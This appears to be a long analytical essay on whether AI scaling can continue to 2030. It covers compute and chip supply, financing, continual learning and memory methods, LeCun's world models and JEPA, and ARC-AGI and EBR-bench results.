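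Growth in computing power may already be slowing. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Another 14 months at that rate would take the record to about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, a much larger site under development, should have only about 3.7 million by then.

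### Chips, memory and packaging

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In 2024, Epoch AI found that chip production depended mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside the processor, and on the advanced packaging that joins the two. By 2026 this memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The second regime relies especially on this memory, because its speed limits how fast a model can write its attempts. Large pretraining runs also lose time as data travels between thousands of chips, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the useful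 compute.

AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. In 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Better use of existing hardware offsets part of this gap. Over a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

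Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, two years to upgrade a chip factory and four to five years to build a new one. Overall, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Investors will probably want to see returns on one step before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the simple trend suggests.

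Spending has not slowed in this way so far. That forecast started with OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, whereas the company's spending on compute has recently tripled each year. xAI also built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. But faster spending and data-centre construction don't shorten the wait for a new chip factory. Chip supply is therefore likely to slow both regimes, and the delay will be hard to avoid once companies have used up the spare capacity of existing factories.

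### Whether revenue can pay for it

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and noted that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI projected that total capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing their spending, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings.

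OpenAI depends even more on outside money. In May, Epoch AI noted Greg Brockman's testimony that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Revenue would have to roughly double from that level to cover the year's compute alone.

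Anthropic's finances look stronger. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance further growth. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt, but wanted 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that lacks Broadcom's protection and ranks behind the other debt for repayment.

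The lenders and Broadcom plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion. Money is the limit most able to stop growth in both regimes at once, though it is not the immediate one. Investors who lose confidence can cancel the next round of projects, whereas a shortage of chips or power raises prices and causes delays.

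### Whether growth can last until 2030

The best argument that scaling can continue is that the largest training runs still use a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI put the share at about 2.5% in 2025. A company can therefore expand its largest run faster than the chip supply grows, by renting more of that supply and using more of what it rents for training. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for current trends to break before 2030. It expected runs 1,000 times larger than those of 2025, on clusters worth about $200 billion, and thought that synthetic data, images and video could make up for the shortage of text.

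The largest run's share of the world's computing power also limits how long this growth can last. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030. No company is likely to control that much of the world's AI hardware. If the run grew 3.75-fold a year instead, its share would reach 19% in 2030, which is conceivable for one very large company but not for several competitors at once.

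The strongest argument for an earlier slowdown is that the leading AI companies' total compute can't keep growing faster than the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and continuing to grow fourfold would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year.

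That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it kept growing at the current rate of 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in four years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $39 trillion, over a third of what the world now produces. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, spending cannot keep growing that fast through 2030.

The argument for a slowdown is stronger for the industry's total compute than for the largest runs, which could probably keep growing near 3.75-fold a year until about 2028 by taking a bigger share of that compute. If they kept that pace through 2030, their compute would grow about 200-fold in four years, and 44% of today's reducible loss would remain under the published Chinchilla exponent. If spending instead stopped growing after two years and each run's compute then rose only with better hardware,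 the increase would be about 32-fold and 59% would remain.

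## Learning from experience after training

More compute can make each new model better than the last, but a released model's parameters stay the same however much work it does. Critics of scaling probably cite this lack of continual learning more often than any other gap. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning step by step from a stream of data whose character keeps changing. At work, this means gaining lasting skills from experience without losing earlier ones.

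### Why deployed models stop learning

A released model can still learn inside its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. In leading models, the window holds about a million tokens. If a user explains a company's filing rules, the explanation stays in the window and affects every token the model computes afterwards. This in-context learning changes the model's output without changing its parameters, and it ends with the session. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a second conversation on the same subject begins with no recollection of the first, unless the system saved notes.

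A model can learn from new experience through further training, but careless training destroys existing skills because the same parameters serve many of them. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by the parameters w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Both parameters start at 1, so the network correctly outputs 2 for an old task with inputs (1, 1). A new task has inputs (1, 0) and correct output 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, since w₂ has no effect on that answer. The network now outputs 4 on the old task. The values w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, but training can find them only if it still includes the old task.

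Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in toy models over 35 years ago, and it still happens in LLMs, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. The article contrasts it with human forgetting, which is gradual and often useful. Developers can prevent much of the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, but they must keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

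Constant updates also create problems for the companies that sell models. Millions of customers share one set of parameters, so information learned from one customer's confidential files could appear in another's answers. And a model that changes every day differs from the version the company tested for safety.

### Six months in a job

In her first week, a new claims handler at a car insurer might know less insurance law than an LLM and need an hour for a claim that a colleague finishes in 20 minutes. Over six months she handles about 1,500 claims and learns which garages pad their bills, which clauses in the company's policies lead to disputes, and whom to ask about flood damage. She also gets better at things she couldn't fully write down, such as noticing that a photograph doesn't fit the driver's story.

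An LLM handles its first insurance claim in minutes, and fairly well. If each claim takes 20,000 tokens of documents and reasoning, 1,500 claims take 30 million tokens, or about 30 full context windows. The model therefore writes notes at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next. If the notes have grown to 20,000 tokens by the sixth month, they contain one token for every 1,500 tokens of experience. The model can easily note a fact, such as a garage's habit of billing for unused paint, but it can record a feel for suspicious photographs only as far as it can put that feel into words. Its basic skill at reading photographs has not changed since the first day. If the insurer rewrites its policies in the fourth month, the model also has to find every note the change made false.

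In return, the insurer can copy the notes to a thousand sessions at once, while a thousand new employees would each need six months.

### Patel, Sutskever and Sutton on what is missing

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help produce his podcast, and found that he couldn't coach them as he would coach a person. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and then leave, so that the next student has only the teacher's written instructions. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, but dropped that forecast in November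 2026.

The saxophone example makes Patel's argument look stronger than it is, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that nobody can learn from a description. Much office work is easier to put into words. Patel's argument applies best to jobs like the claims handler's, where part of the skill is making judgements she can't explain.

Ilya Sutskever sees a different problem. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who does nearly as well after 100 hours, he said, will probably have the better career. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would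 transform what models can do.

If Sutskever is right, letting a model update its parameters at work would not be enough. A good employee changes a habit after one or two corrections, but a model that needs hundreds of examples to do the same would rarely get them from a single job.

Richard Sutton wants to replace the approach altogether. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that any model of the world is an approximation that needs constant correction, and they consider synthetic data a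 big mistake. They aim to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

The big world hypothesis is plausible, but it implies only that some part of the system has to keep changing, and that part could be a file of notes. Sutton and Javed's argument rules out LLMs only if notes and context can't hold enough of what an agent learns.

Some LLM developers share the concern. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting at which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly made continual learning central to its research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record.

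### How much data people and models need

Sutskever's complaint is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on similar amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

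That ratio ignores that Llama 3 learned far more facts, in more languages, than any child knows, and that children also learn through their senses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and Yann LeCun has used estimates of 2 to 20 megabytes a second for the data the eyes send to the brain. This gives between 10^14 and 10^15 bytes, or roughly 2 to 20 times the size of Llama 3's text. But most of this data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason, so vision can't explain most of the difference.

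Evolution did some of the learning too, but it could pass on less than a gigabyte of information, since the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. A trillion-parameter network takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a full set of trained connections, but it could pass on a good learning procedure, useful drives and the layout of the brain.

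Size may be part of the answer, since the brain has orders of magnitude more connections than any frontier model. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) suggests training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large training steps. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, then generalise much as people do. Gwern considers the idea unlikely to be correct.

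Under the known scaling laws, making a model larger does little to reduce the data it needs. An infinitely large network would remove the part of Chinchilla's loss that comes from its limited size, so the part that comes from limited data could rise from 0.16 to almost 0.25 without changing the total loss. With the published constants, that would cut the data needed to about 23% of what Chinchilla used. This is a saving of a little over fourfold, and the gap to a child is 100,000-fold, so ordinary pretraining is unlikely to become as sample-efficient as a child through larger models alone.

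The comparison favours the models if pretraining is counted as replacing both evolution and schooling, because what then matters at work is how quickly the finished model learns something new. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, measures this by counting actions. The human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved between requests, needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. It notes that the environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Each environment also takes a person only minutes, so the result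 is little evidence about learning that builds up over weeks.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test learning over a longer period. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. One playthrough of the tested segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI gives the models the rulebook and a card database and tells them that only their last playthroughs count. The models can keep notes, but their parameters never change. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

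Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models' scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The details of play show why practice didn't help. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 from random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem. The models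 also made limited use of good advice, although a later guide with more specific steps helped more.

Epoch AI then changed its learning score to a model's result after ten playthroughs minus its result in a separate run of only two. At first these scores were near zero or negative. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, outside auditors praised the game but warned that the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. They also found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes.

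In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's page for the researcher Benjamin Ou. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because the benchmark would otherwise have tested whether a model could find a single trick. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models completed two to three more.

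Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch AI measures people's learning differently, as the change from their first two playthroughs to their last two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, so this measure may overstate how much they learned, and the remaining gap between models and people could be smaller than it looks.

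These results weaken the claim that learning from practice requires a new mechanism, because the improvement came from better models that still relied on notes and summaries. However, developers may have trained these models on similar tasks, which Epoch AI had thought could plausibly raise scores. Ten playthroughs also correspond to only 20 to 40 hours of human play. Longer practice had brought little extra benefit to earlier models by September, when Epoch AI dropped its runs of 18 playthroughs.

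### Remedies that leave the parameters fixed

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, so that less experience has to go into notes. But standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. A longer window also doesn't always help. When Epoch AI let models keep several hundred thousand more tokens before compaction, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher on EBR-bench, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower and three other models dropped slightly.

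Memory files and retrieval reduce the amount a model has to read. With a memory file, the model keeps its own notes and reads them at each step. With retrieval, software stores many memories, searches for those most similar to the current task and adds a few to the context. Retrieval can hold far more than any context window, but it misses a useful memory if nothing in the new task resembles it.

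*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) compared these methods on six kinds of work, including database queries, sales forecasting and changes to a codebase. In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about a product-review database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables, and some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

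To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The next table gives results for systems that all use GPT-5.4.

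| Method | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of ten memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history kept in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Coding agent with compaction (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Retrieval produced as much gain as the full history, but its overall score was lower because it started lower. The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history. Elaborate memory systems therefore had no clear benefit over keeping the full history in the context window. Models often kept using wrong early conclusions after feedback had contradicted them, as an AI claims handler might keep applying an old policy.

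These results come from tests of early-2026 models on sequences of tens of problems. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update parameters. Later progress on EBR-bench suggests that newer models would probably do better with the same tools.

### Remedies that change the parameters

A system can update its parameters on new material while in use. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage as a list of implications and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the rewrites that led to the most correct answers after this training. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it, accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. Training on the original passage alone added less than one point. But when the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

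Changing fewer parameters reduces this damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) added a large table of memory slots to a network, with each token using only a few slots. To teach the network new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The network's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts equally well. This is the strongest evidence here that forgetting is a solvable engineering problem, though learning isolated facts is much easier than learning a job.

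Another approach, test-time training, trains the network in small steps as it reads a document, which compresses the text into parameters instead of keeping every token available. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Its predictions improved with longer context as much as those of a standard transformer, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. The standard transformer remained much better at finding exact details. The method reduces the computation needed for a long context, but it hasn't yet been shown to let a model accumulate skill over months.

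Continual backpropagation addresses a different problem, loss of plasticity. A network that trains on one task after another gradually loses the ability to learn anything new or relearn what it has forgotten, according to the Alberta research institute Amii. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) with a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. Standard training reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the last, about as good as a simple linear model.

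Their algorithm tracks how much each unit in the network contributes to the output. It regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values, which restores some of the variety the network had before training. With these resets, the network kept its ability to learn throughout the sequence.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The image experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it retained of the old ones. The networks were also far smaller than an LLM.

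Some architectures try to combine quick learning with lasting memory by updating different parts at different speeds. The fast parts store recent events, and the slow parts protect established skills. Neuroscientists have long described the hippocampus and cortex in similar terms, and Shane Legg's suggestion of training an episodic memory back into the model follows the same idea. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) presents a network of this kind, called Hope, built by Google researchers. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57% on language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer of the same size. This is promising, but the tests mostly measure general ability, not the retention of skills from months of work.

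In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton describes OaK, his design for an agent in which every component keeps learning. The agent also learns a separate learning speed for each parameter, plans with a model of its environment, and keeps creating new abstractions. OaK's success would be a paradigm shift because it would replace the current learning procedure. Sparse memory and test-time training would be evolutions of the current paradigm, since they could be added to large pretrained networks.

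### The case that no breakthrough is needed

Scaling may be enough if models learn well within their context and developers retrain them often. Rapid progress on EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 supports the first condition. Many jobs also depend on less private knowledge than Patel's argument suggests. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight books, and few employers could write that much about a single role. Some very difficult work needs hardly any on-the-job learning. For example, a mathematical problem comes with its definitions, and AI systems solved several famous problems in November 2026.

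Retraining is slower, but what a model learns from it can last longer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, so customers waited only a few months for each new set of parameters. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) showed that developers can match full retraining by continuing to train an existing model, adjusting the learning rate and mixing in some old data. For new English text, 5% old data was enough. Reinforcement learning also seems to preserve more of a model's earlier skills than ordinary fine-tuning does for the same gain on a new task (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025, *RL's Razor*).

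A developer can also pool the experience of many copies of a model, which no employer can do with its staff. If a thousand copies each handle 100 claims a day, together they handle 100,000 in a day, as many as the claims handler would in about 33 years. Poor sample efficiency matters less with that much data.

Pooling customers' records to train a shared model works best for skills that many customers need. It doesn't help with one insurer's unwritten habits, and customers may refuse to share their records. Training also requires knowing which claims the model handled well, and that information may arrive months later or never. For such work, the developer must again build artificial tasks and graders, with their costs and quality problems.

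Reinforcement learning might teach a model how to learn, which would help the case for pure scaling. For example, a developer could treat ten playthroughs of a game as one long attempt and reward only the scores in the last two. Training would then favour the kinds of exploration and note-taking in the early playthroughs that led to high scores later. This uses existing methods, and practice on enough different games and jobs might produce a general skill at learning from notes.

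The difficulty is that the attempts are long, so each result would take about ten times as much compute as a single playthrough. An attempt that covered six months of work would be longer still, and few jobs can be simulated faithfully for that long. Developers would have to train on practice lasting hours or days and hope that the skill carries over to months. Sutskever thinks today's models lack that kind of generalisation, and EBR-bench, with its ten games, is too short to show whether they do.

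## World models and the discovery of new concepts

Some researchers think the main problem with LLMs is what they learn in training. They argue that predicting text can't teach a system how the physical world behaves, or that it can't lead the system to concepts people have not already written down. If they are right, more compute would not fix the problem, and learning on the job would help little.

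### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to LLMs at his startup, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. The term is loose, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) that it has come to stand for every shortcoming of existing AI.

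Next-token prediction suits text because a model can give a probability to each token in a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, and the spread of those probabilities expresses its uncertainty. A model can't do the same for whole video frames because there are too many possible frames to list. Even a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours has about 10^4,932 possible states, and a camera frame has far more. A network could instead predict one value for each pixel, but then it averages over possible futures. If a ball may roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error shows a faint ball in both places, even though the real ball will be in only one.

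Noise adds to the problem. Suppose a frame has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Blowing leaves fill 5,000 of them, and their brightness changes unpredictably with a variance of 0.04, so even the best prediction leaves a squared error of 5,000 × 0.04 = 200. A ball covers 100 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5. Predicting it in the wrong place makes 200 pixels wrong by 0.5 each, which adds 200 × 0.25 = 50. Learning how the ball moves therefore removes only a fifth of the error, and the rest comes from leaves that nobody needs to predict. In a September 2026 lecture reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun called predicting pixels a false problem.

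He also argues that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, this is about 0.005%. But the formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often recover by checking their work and trying again, and they could hardly have written the long proofs of 2026 without doing so.

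The argument about pixels has held up better, though newer video generators avoid the blurred average by sampling one possible future. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes Google's Genie 3, which turns a text prompt into a realistic scene that an agent can explore for a few minutes, though the agent can do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, a startup that builds a similar system, wrote that the output of both systems is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is."

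### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Take a robot arm that is about to push a cup. An encoder network first turns the current camera frame, x_t, into a much shorter list of numbers, s_t, called the latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes this state and the planned action, a_t, and predicts the next state. Once the arm has moved, the encoder also processes the new frame, and training reduces the distance between the predicted state and the encoded one:

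loss = ‖predictor(s_t, a_t) − encoder(x_{t+1})‖²

Because no part of the system reconstructs the image, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out whatever the predictor can't forecast, such as flickering reflections on the table, while keeping the position of the cup.

This objective alone has a useless solution. If an encoder gives the same output for every frame, the next state is perfectly predictable and the loss falls to zero. Developers call this collapse and add a constraint to prevent it. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) requires the states to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, meaning they must spread out evenly in all directions, which a constant output can't do.

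A deeper weakness is that some details are important but hard to predict. A self-driving car must not ignore a pedestrian's sudden turn, for example. The constraint against collapse pushes the encoder to keep more information, but the basic objective does not distinguish a turning pedestrian from a moving leaf. To make that distinction, the designer has to rely on the training data or add an objective tied to action.

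To plan with such a model, the software tests many possible actions in the predictor and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. This saves a lot of computation by not generating the intermediate frames.

### Results so far

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could move unfamiliar objects on command. LeWAM trains the predictor together with a component that proposes actions. Balestriero reports that, compared with earlier JEPAs, LeWAM raised the success rate in visual planning from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32.3 times faster.

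These are large gains, but LeWAM still failed more than half of the long tasks. The comparison is also with other JEPAs, so it gives no evidence that the approach beats LLMs at anything they do well. LeCun hopes that such models will eventually simulate cause and effect in abstract matters too, such as launching a product in a new market, but published results are far from that. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's prediction target but found current models brittle.

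AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and, according to Transformer, has no plans to earn revenue. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) repeats a complaint from a TechCrunch report that outsiders can't judge the company's progress because it has disclosed little about its methods or results. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. To improve as much as language models have since then, world models need far more data. First-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text, so companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If this approach succeeds, it will also need a lot of scaling.

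### What models miss in pictures

If LLMs have a poor grasp of the physical world, they should struggle with simple questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question. The models had no tools and answered every question six times.

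Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. On the strictest score, which requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from low to high added only 3.1 percentage points on visual tasks, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and symbolic ones. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, the opposite of the models.

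A likely reason is that an LLM reasons about an image only after an encoder has turned it into tokens. If those tokens don't record that one mug stands partly behind another, further text can't recover that detail. This fits LeCun's view that language can't replace perception, and it also limits what the second scaling regime can do through thinking time alone.

The weakness may not be permanent. On the strict visual score, Claude Fable 5.1 got 30.5% in August's version and Fable 5.2 got 62.4% a few months later, while GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%. The models are also closer to people than the strict score suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers removed the ones people found hard, whereas Astra answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try. Someone with a steady 90.8% chance on each attempt would get 16 right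 in a row only 21% of the time.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a wider gap. It has 2,876 visual questions, chosen because people can solve them, and the strongest of eight models got 65.6% right within three attempts. Vision is still a weakness, although the rapid gains within one model family suggest that ordinary development can reduce it. Neither test involves acting in the world, where LeCun expects the largest gap.

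### World models inside language models

Predicting text can produce a world model of a sort. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that its internal activity represented the state of the board and that it used this representation to choose moves. A later study trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. They predicted the directions on familiar routes almost perfectly, despite having a faulty model of the city. The map implied by their outputs contained impossible streets, and they did badly when asked for a detour.

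Newer LLMs can also write a world model as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models play unfamiliar games by turning each game's rules into code. The software tested this code against everything that had happened so far in the game, and the model revised it when a prediction failed. The model then used the code to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to the models' parameters.

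This is close to what advocates of neurosymbolic AI have long recommended. They want to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with explicit symbols and rules that a program can manipulate exactly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra builds symbolic world models, but asks how robust the ability is. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a step in a plan. When it could run code, it wrote a solver for a maze and later added separate programs for combat and moving guards.

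Marcus is right that symbols help, but Astra learned through training to write and use them as text and code. Its success therefore weakens the case for building a separate symbolic module into the architecture.

Symbolic methods can be very cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53%. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, has a more ambitious use for symbols. He argues that an LLM can only recombine what it has stored, and his company, Unreasonable Labs, aims to give it a graph of concepts that keeps changing. The company's showpiece was a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar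 when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem.

### Chollet's tests of learning

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. A developer can make a program good at chess by giving it enough training games or built-in knowledge, so a high chess rating reveals little about how the program would handle an unfamiliar task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

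His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games, and its scoring counts actions, so a solver that tries everything at random scores poorly.

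| Version | Release | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3 0%, GPT-4o about 5% | o3 preview 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | GPT-5.2 Pro 54.2% (December 2025); competition winner 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% | GPT-6 Astra 99.9% (September 2026); GPT-6.2 Astra 100% (December 2026) |

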